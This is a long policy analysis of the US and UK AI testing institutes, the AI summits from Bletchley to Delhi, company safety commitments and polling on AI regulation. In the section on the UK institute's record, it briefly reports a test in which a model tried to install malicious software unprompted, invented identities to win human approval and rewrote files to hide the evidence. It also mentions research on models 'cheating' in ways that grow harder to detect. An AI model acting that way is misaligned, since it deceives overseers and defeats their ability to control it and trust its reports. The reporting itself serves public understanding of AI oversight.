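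The centre was never legally independent, since it always answered to a cabinet secretary. But its technical staff could test a model and publish the result without first going through the president's advisers. They lost much of that freedom in 2026, although no statute, rule or budget changed.

By October the centre also had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The remit stayed the same, so the renaming was not a reversal.

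### Ten million dollars a year

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Trump administration thus kept the centre's basic budget flat while the models and the list of tasks grew. The Associated Press put the sum at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the gap at almost six to one, because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund to the centre's budget. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. By either estimate, the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, was spending far less than Britain on testing their products.

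Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", since the specialists it needs can earn much more at private companies.

### Who defended it, and what they got

CAISI had better-connected defenders than section 4.2 of Biden's order did. When the body was still US AISI, companies and research groups wrote to Congress to ask for a permanent legal basis for it. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to provide one, and in February 2026 two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a new version, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte argued that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

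The June halt prompted more of CAISI's supporters to speak up. OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and talked to administration officials about preserving its power. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre keep working and, "to the extent possible", publishing. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he focused on competition more than public safety, saying that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously to advance Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

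That bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule capped what the committee could add. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had put the higher figure in a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, but it lost the support of most Democrats because of a clause overriding some state AI laws.

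The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. On a related issue, five Senate Democrats sent a letter on 3 August asking the administration to explain how it decided to restrict access to advanced models and calling for a process set out in statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

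By November these efforts had produced one unanimous House committee vote but had not changed the centre's situation. It had no statute, no permanent director and no new money from Congress, and the Associated Press found that it had stopped publishing research. Its survival is also hard to credit to its defenders. Transformer judged in July that CAISI was sidelined but not under threat, and the administration had its own reasons to keep a body that could examine Chinese models and deal with American companies. Industry support may have helped persuade Lutnick in 2025 that the centre was useful, but he could have reached the same view without it.

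The defenders achieved so little partly because they relied on access to officials, and their opponents had better access. OpenAI could talk to officials, but Cairncross was one himself and had the Treasury secretary as an ally. Most of the defenders also cared more about the centre existing than about it being independent. Companies had reason to prefer a civilian tester they knew to security agencies that might delay a release, but less reason to fight for published findings about their products. Kratsios supported both a statute and more money for the centre, but he was also one of the two White House officials who helped run it.

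Voters were largely absent from this dispute. A July 2026 poll found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*). Those respondents were at most a possible constituency for CAISI. They would have been harder to mobilise over the halt than over a closure, because officials gave the instruction in private and could defend it on national security grounds.

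A statute would have made the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself have stopped anyone from removing its director or halting its reports. Congress would also have had to limit who could dismiss the director and require the centre to publish.

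## The renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute

Britain's institute had no more legal protection than its American counterpart, but it fared much better after its name changed. It began as a taskforce in April 2023, when Sunak's government announced £100 million for a team to work on foundation models. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. In June, he appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the Financial Times two months earlier against a race to "God-like AI". Around the time of the Bletchley summit that November, Sunak turned the taskforce into a lasting institute inside the science department by ministerial decision.

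The taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, listed advisers from both sides of the later argument over the institute's name. The board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, researchers worried about losing control of AI, as well as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Hogarth therefore had some grounds for saying in 2025 that the institute had concentrated on security from the start.

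The institute cannot approve or ban a model. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, often after removing restrictions found in the public versions, and gives the developers its findings, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Under its old name, the institute tested an Anthropic model before the model's release, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

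Sunak had also given the institute softer subjects, including bias in systems for transport or the emergency services, and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) points out that the institute had invited grant applications on both.

### What Kyle changed

Kyle said the new name referred to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects including how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The UK government announced that the institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre.

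In his letter to the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) added that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Meyer had asked the government on the day of the announcement who would now monitor bias, and had received no reply by the time he published. Kyle's letter answered that question, but neither the challenge nor the assurance work comes with the institute's access to unreleased models.

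Kyle also claimed that the change "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He cited no poll or consultation, and few voters are likely to have had any expectations of the institute.

### Two readings of the new name

Some critics thought Britain was falling into line with Trump. Kyle announced the change days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement and Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Meyer concluded that the institute would no longer watch for harms to society and no longer seemed focused on AI "running amok". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the government appeared to have stopped treating bias and discrimination as a priority.

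Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the prospect of the institute examining the dangers of using frontier models in defence, where an adversary could exploit their weaknesses or extract the sensitive data used to train them. But she feared that superficial checks, made in the name of "security", would clear these systems too early, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. In the press release announcing the new name, the government also said it would explore using Anthropic's Claude in public services, which made the science department a prospective partner of a company whose models its own institute tested.

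Kyle may instead have changed the name to protect the institute's work. "Safety" had become an unwelcome word in Washington, and Britain depended on American companies and an American partner institute. Kyle's written statement, repeated in the House of Lords and published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), fits this reading. He said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and he praised American companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously". In September 2025 the two governments promised to advance the partnership between their institutes, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. But Kyle did not say in the press release, the letter or the statement that he chose the name for diplomatic reasons. That motive is inferred from the timing, and the partnership might have continued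 under the old name.

The readings conflict most sharply over loss of control. The press release did not mention it. Kyle had raised it in Munich, where he said that losing oversight and control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. Ten days later he raised it again in both the letter and the statement, and in the statement he called the institute "critical" to dealing with such risks. Meyer's doubt was fair at the time, because he had only the first announcement to go on.

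### The record since February 2025

The institute's funding suggests that ministers did not mean to run it down. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged it £240 million in the spending review of June 2025, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted. In October 2026 a later chancellor, John Healey, included £120 million for it in a Budget package, according to Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* puts the new money in that Budget at £500 million, but this also covers cyber-defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The comparison with the American centre in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) implies that the institute spends roughly $80 million a year.

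The staff changes are more ambiguous. In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director, and Transformer described the appointment as cementing the focus on national security. His predecessor, Oliver Ilott, had moved up to run AI policy for the whole department. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had become the prime minister's AI adviser in August. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. The intelligence world gained influence over the institute, but people from the original project also kept or gained influence over the government, so they still had the kind of inside access that had created the institute.

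Its published research is the best test of whether loss of control stayed in the remit. In December 2025 the institute issued its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing. Most of the headline findings concerned misuse:

- Models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9% in 2023.
- Some models beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry.
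- Testers needed several hours, instead of minutes, to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

The institute had also looked for abilities linked to autonomy. It found early signs of them in tightly controlled experiments but no model that behaved harmfully of its own accord, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

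The findings became more alarming in 2026. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, which led other governments to ask for advice. By August its testers had seen a Mythos model try to install malicious software without specific instructions. The model invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, then rewrote files to hide the evidence. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. Eastern Eye reports that the institute had never seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

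The institute also studied what it calls cheating, in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks rules it was given. Its work suggests that cheating may become harder to detect as models improve, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

At the end of November, the two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the prime minister in a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter is evidence that the institute had not abandoned the old safety agenda.

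The critics were wrong about loss of control but right about harms to society. None of the trends report's headline findings concerned bias, and nothing suggests that the institute has resumed work on it. Khlaaf's warning is harder to assess. The institute exposed dangerous behaviour in the models of a company that had a partnership with the institute's parent department, which is evidence against its being a rubber stamp, but outsiders still cannot know what it found and did not disclose.

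The renaming was mostly a change of words, but it included a small reversal on bias, the part of the remit that mattered most to digital-rights and civil-society groups. These groups objected the same day, and Kyle ignored them without visible consequences. The rest of the remit had no mass following either, but it grew. Ministers kept it because they wanted to know what the models could do, and because the institute gave Britain, which has no leading AI developer of its own, some standing with countries that do.

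### The AI bill

Labour made a larger retreat on AI legislation, which it never introduced. Its 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The government first planned a narrow bill requiring these companies to submit models to the institute for testing. By June 2025 it had put the bill off, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration and partly for fear of discouraging investment, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax (*Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*). Kyle then planned to introduce a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament. When he left the department that September, the government had not even published a consultation.

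*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability: someone can observe the conduct in question, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. The institute can observe only what companies choose to show it, and it has no power to demand an explanation or penalise anyone. The narrow bill would at least have let it observe companies' conduct without depending on their goodwill. According to City AM, three-quarters of the public supported giving the institute statutory powers, but ministers evidently thought they could safely disappoint these supporters.

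The government treated musicians and writers with more care than supporters of safety testing. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush were among the artists who opposed a plan to let companies train AI on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. The House of Lords backed them with an amendment that would have made AI companies declare their use of such work. The government refused to give way, but Kyle promised an economic assessment and a parliamentary working group, and he wanted the wider bill to cover copyright. The comparison is useful because both groups were dealing with the same minister in the same months. The artists, who had famous names, a clear grievance and allies in the Lords, won promises and a place on the agenda, while the government postponed the bill that supporters of safety testing wanted. Having a constituency therefore seems to have helped, though neither side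 got an AI law, and adding copyright to a bill on frontier models may have made it harder to finish.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* records that the bill had still not appeared by September and that peers complained about the broken promise. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new bill. The government rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency.

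The Labour MP Alex Sobel then introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligent AI. The bill defined superintelligent AI by its ability to overcome or bypass the human authorities responsible for Britain's security. Parliament scheduled a debate for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support, which this one lacked. It matters mainly because advocates were now openly campaigning, through an MP and a public demand, on a subject they had once raised mostly in private meetings.

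Ministers responded with warmer language but few commitments. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The nearest thing to a law was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords. Narayan wanted to amend it to cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious AI incidents, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Polo thought even the reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, rather than on AI developers. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described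 a government that could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's judgment that AI had been a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office. In late November, a cyber-attack that he believed AI had assisted forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and the institute's letter arrived within days. He set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027. He also promised to pass the cyber bill, but did not announce an AI bill.

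Whether the missing bill counts as a reversal is debatable, since there was never a law to undo. But delaying an announced policy can do as much damage as a repeal. This delay left the institute dependent on voluntary access, which became a practical problem in September 2026.

### The American request

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic that month not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. The office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had stopped CAISI's public reports in June, made the request. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems first and applied the same policy to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report.

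The damage is hard to measure. De Zoete acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, but he said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. If the American policy covered every new model, either Astra had already passed its American tests or the policy was less strict than the official claimed. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so Britain had not been singled out. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted.

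On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, and he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not Mythos 5.1.

The institute regained its access through the same kind of contact that had created it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Narayan. He mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. No public campaign played a visible part, and it is hard to see how one could have, because the people who had cut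 off the models answered to Trump rather than to British voters.

The shelved bill would have been only a partial remedy, because Parliament can require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain but has much less power over a company that keeps a model inside the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Narayan seemed aware of how little he had secured. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

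## From Bletchley to Paris and Delhi: how the AI summits turned from safety

The AI summits were even easier to redirect than the two institutes. They had no permanent secretariat, and each host chose a theme and drafted a new text for its guests to endorse. A host that had lost interest in severe risks could write about something else without repealing anything agreed at Bletchley.

### Four texts compared

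At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union warned in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They singled out cyber-security and biotechnology, and treated loss of control as a separate danger from deliberate misuse. They resolved to study these risks together, develop policies suited to each country and support an international research network. They qualified much of this with "as appropriate" or a reminder that national approaches might differ. They gave a date only for their next meeting, which they looked forward to holding in 2024.

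They met again in Seoul, where leaders and ministers produced separate texts. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them all. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", the first sign of a broader agenda. But the next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote the most specific passage on severe risk that any of the four summits produced. They described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed neither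 text.

The signatories of the Paris statement of February 2025, including China, agreed to reduce the "digital divide" between those with and without access to AI, start a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, pay more attention to AI's environmental impact and set up a network of observatories on jobs. CSIS's list of the agreed actions contains no thresholds. The statement did include "safe" in a list of desirable qualities, beside "transparent" and "secure and trustworthy", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

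The declaration from the Delhi summit a year later, reproduced in full in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain "safety" or "risk", while "voluntary" occurs ten times. Most of it consists of governments "taking note" of optional projects on skills, energy efficiency and access to computing. At Bletchley in 2023, governments had affirmed that deepening their understanding of the potential risks was "especially urgent". They noted in the Delhi declaration's one short passage on security that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The similarity in wording may be accidental, but the change fairly reflects how much the summits' priorities had shifted.

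Some press coverage made the Delhi declaration sound more cautious than it was. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) described a cautious tone on dangers ranging from misinformation to devastating new pathogens, but the declaration mentions neither.

Delhi had by far the most endorsers. The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. Size may explain part of the change in content, though only the host can decide what the negotiation is about. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS thought the larger group made consensus much harder. Still, the Bletchley signatories already included the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, and they agreed on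 the word "catastrophic".

None of the four texts was legally binding. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classed the Paris statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. So between 2023 and 2026 the summits lost a shared description of the problem and a plan for further work on it, including the thresholds, but no legal duties.

### The French agenda

French President Emmanuel Macron wanted the Paris summit to be about optimism and opportunity. Its themes were innovation and investment, culture, environmental sustainability and the inclusion of poorer countries. He invited so many people partly because he hoped to attract money to French AI companies, and he announced commitments of more than €109 billion. India co-chaired the summit and then hosted the next one, so the two governments that moved the series away from safety began that shift together.

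Macron told the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward", the BBC reported. According to DW, his closing speech called for cutting red tape and also defended rules that would make AI trustworthy. But CSIS noted that when he described a European model for AI, he talked about protecting intellectual property, creativity and children, and did not mention fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness, the usual terms of EU policy since 2020.

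Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also talked about investment. She said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". More than 60 European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and she promised to add €50 billion through a new programme, InvestAI. The EU later delayed parts of its AI Act.

JD Vance, giving his first foreign address as vice president, spoke just before her and left without hearing her speech. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He said that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, pushed American companies towards censorship, and that its data protection law made it too complicated for small firms to sell in Europe. He also warned other countries that using cheap technology from authoritarian states, a reference to China,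 meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

Vance's speech became the symbol of the turn away from safety, but came too late to have caused it. A draft of the statement dated 30 January, which Transformer's *Leaked* published in the week before the summit, already "barely mentions AI risks". The EU's member states approved the statement on 6 February, five days before the speech. Trump's officials could have influenced the draft in private during their first ten days in office. But the French had moved frontier risks down the agenda by July 2024, while Biden was still president, so Trump's officials would have been pushing for a change that was already under way.

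### The scientific report and the protests

One product of Bletchley did reach Paris intact. In 2023 the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The ministers in Seoul welcomed an interim version and looked forward to the final one, which appeared a week before the Paris summit as the first *International AI Safety Report*. Its roughly one hundred contributors concluded that general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or to people losing control of it.

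The leaders gave the report almost no place in the official programme, and Bengio presented it at side events instead. CSIS described researchers and campaigners as holding, in effect, a separate and lively summit away from the main stage. They had some success there, as China announced its own body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, although it works differently from the British and American ones.

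Two protests drew the most attention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the summit's statement vague and unambitious and asked countries not to sign it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He wanted the next summit to prioritize keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian countries, the security risks of AI, and its effect on work. On security, he asked governments to make companies disclose their safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure dangerous abilities. The Delhi declaration has a section on retraining workers, which partly addresses AI's effect on work, but it has almost nothing on the other two subjects.

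Some critics of the AI industry were glad to see the old agenda go. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also described a missed opportunity, but they welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about threats to human existence. Supporters of Biden's order had been divided over the same issue. In Paris, the people most likely to complain about a weak statement therefore could not agree on what was missing from it.

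### What Britain and the United States refused to sign

Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) contains a common mistake in its headline. No safety declaration was on offer in Paris. The US and UK declined to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the article's first sentence describes correctly. Safety campaigners had also wanted governments to decline it.

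The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS relays reports that American officials disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections fit Trump's programme in early 2025, and none of them concerns testing or catastrophic risk. Vance's speech is much better evidence of the administration's turn against the safety agenda than the refusal is.

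Britain objected that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little to address "harder questions" about national security, though a spokesperson said the government agreed with much of it. Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cyber-security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with in the statement.

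Downing Street denied that Britain had followed Washington, but the denial was not very convincing. American objections were already public on Monday 10 February, when Peter Kyle said that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. A day later the prime minister's spokesperson said that officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position".

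Britain's decision to sign in Delhi adds to the doubt about its stated reasons for refusing in Paris. The Delhi declaration was no clearer about global governance and did not address the hard questions about national security. If those had been the decisive objections in 2025, they should have ruled out the Delhi text as well. One difference was that the United States was also signing. This doesn't prove that Britain followed the United States both times, since the government may also have wanted to avoid offending India or have decided that its first refusal had achieved nothing.

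The United States signed the Delhi declaration without returning to the Bletchley agenda. "We totally reject global governance of AI", Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit on 20 February. The same day, the United States signed a separate declaration with India, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that both the US and China had endorsed the main declaration when it came out late the next day. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute took the American endorsement as a sign that the industry approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was more positive, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential". Kak's view seems more accurate, since an administration that rejected global governance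 in principle found nothing in the text to object to.

### The companies' promises

The most concrete result of the early summits came from companies. On the first day in Seoul, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had negotiated. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) sets out what they promised:

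- to publish a safety framework, before the Paris summit, explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models
- to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they would avoid crossing them
- in the most extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

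The third promise went well beyond the reporting duties in Biden's order, but those duties were legally binding while they were in force. The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and would judge for themselves whether they had crossed them.

Bengio welcomed the promises at the time but said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. For that to happen, the public would have to read the frameworks, or at least journalists and campaigners would have to read them and object publicly to the bad ones.

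Many of the signatories had complied with the commitments by the time of the Paris summit, according to CSIS. None of them presented its framework there, and they used the stage to show off new products. The deadline set in Seoul still seems to have had some effect, since it gave companies a date after which people would notice a missing framework. Other organisations signed later, and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20. But publishing a framework is the easiest of the three promises to keep and to check. The promise to stop would be tested only when a company had a valuable model that it could not make safe enough.

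Anthropic weakened its own version of that promise in February 2026. In September 2023 it had published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, dropped the pledge and relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

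It is debatable whether this broke the Seoul commitment. The wording agreed in 2024 makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind, but it applies only above thresholds that each company defines, and Anthropic could say that it had not crossed one. Nobody was responsible for settling the question. Rishi Sunak and Yoon Suk Yeol, who had co-chaired the Seoul summit, were both out of office, and the Delhi declaration, published three days before the new policy took effect, does not mention the commitments.

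Competition explains Anthropic's decision more directly than the lack of a public constituency does. A company that pauses alone takes all the losses, and its rivals may build the dangerous model anyway. Customers, investors or employees could in principle have made dropping the pledge more damaging than keeping it, but only if they cared more about a conditional promise than about the company's competitive position. A law that applied to every developer would have removed much of the problem, at least among companies within its reach. In Paris, Amodei had made the narrower request that governments enforce transparency about safety plans.

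### Who could have punished a government

Voters would have had trouble noticing that anything had been lost. The Paris statement did not repeal the Bletchley declaration, which stayed on the British government's website, and no official lost budget or powers because of it. Even voters who followed the summits closely would have struggled to say which government to blame, because about sixty had signed the statement.

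Macron had the most influence over the Paris text and the least to fear from voters, because he could not stand for a third consecutive term in 2027. A French campaign for AI safety would have had to reach him by the first half of 2024, when his officials were settling the agenda, and compete with the prospect of €109 billion in investment. British supporters of the Bletchley approach had no vote in France. Officials from the other EU governments approved the statement by written procedure, voting without a meeting, and finished the day after the procedure opened. Trump had little reason to worry that his supporters would resent his refusal to sign an international statement about inclusivity and the environment, and he may have expected some to like it.

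Lord Effingham raised Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration in the House of Lords on 7 July 2025, almost five months after the summit. Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, replied in a one-page letter that repeated the government's February explanation almost word for word and restated its ambition to bring forward AI legislation. The government could treat the matter as routine correspondence because nobody in either House was threatening to withhold anything it needed.

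The organised groups that took an interest disagreed about whether Britain should sign. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that refusing would undercut Britain's credibility on safe AI. The Future of Life Institute had asked governments to refuse. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it left room to work closely with American partners. A minister who wanted to please the supporters of AI safety could not have told from these positions whether to sign.

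Other governments could object more easily than the public because they attended the summits and could refuse to sign. Britain claimed to have objected in roughly this way, and the statement went ahead without it. Some European officials were disappointed enough to tell CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so they could concentrate on existing work in the UN and elsewhere. The summits have continued, and the next is due in Geneva in 2027.

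A public constituency could therefore have done very little through the summits themselves. Its best chance of preserving what governments had agreed at Bletchley and Seoul was to press its own legislature to turn one of the promises into law before the next host changed the agenda. The Seoul commitments were the obvious candidate, because the companies had already accepted them in writing, and the British bill on testing frontier models would have partly overlapped with them.

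## Majority support for AI regulation in the polls, and why it had little force in 2025

A campaign to put the promises made at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits into law would have started with most of the public nominally on its side. Since 2023, pollsters in the United States and Britain have asked about AI regulation in many different ways, and a clear majority has almost always chosen the more cautious answer. Governments could go against that majority at little political risk, because very few of its members named AI when pollsters asked what mattered most to them.

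### What people said they wanted

Most of the main American polls up to the end of 2025 asked people to choose between caution and speed:

- In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 voters whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up. They chose slowing down by 72% to 8%. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, paid for the poll.
- In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. "Not far enough" led by 58% to 21%.
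- In April and May 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% said yes, 9% preferred speed with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead of China in technology.
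- In the same month the Axios Harris poll asked how companies should build AI. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted them to go slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted speed even at the price of mistakes.
- In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) published its own survey, in which nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe.
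- In December 2025 Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose care, as Balara (2025) reported.

The AI Policy Institute also asked people to compare whole systems of regulation. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% supported compulsory safety measures together with approval from a government board before release. Only 7% wanted no regulation of developers, fewer than would have banned AI development altogether.

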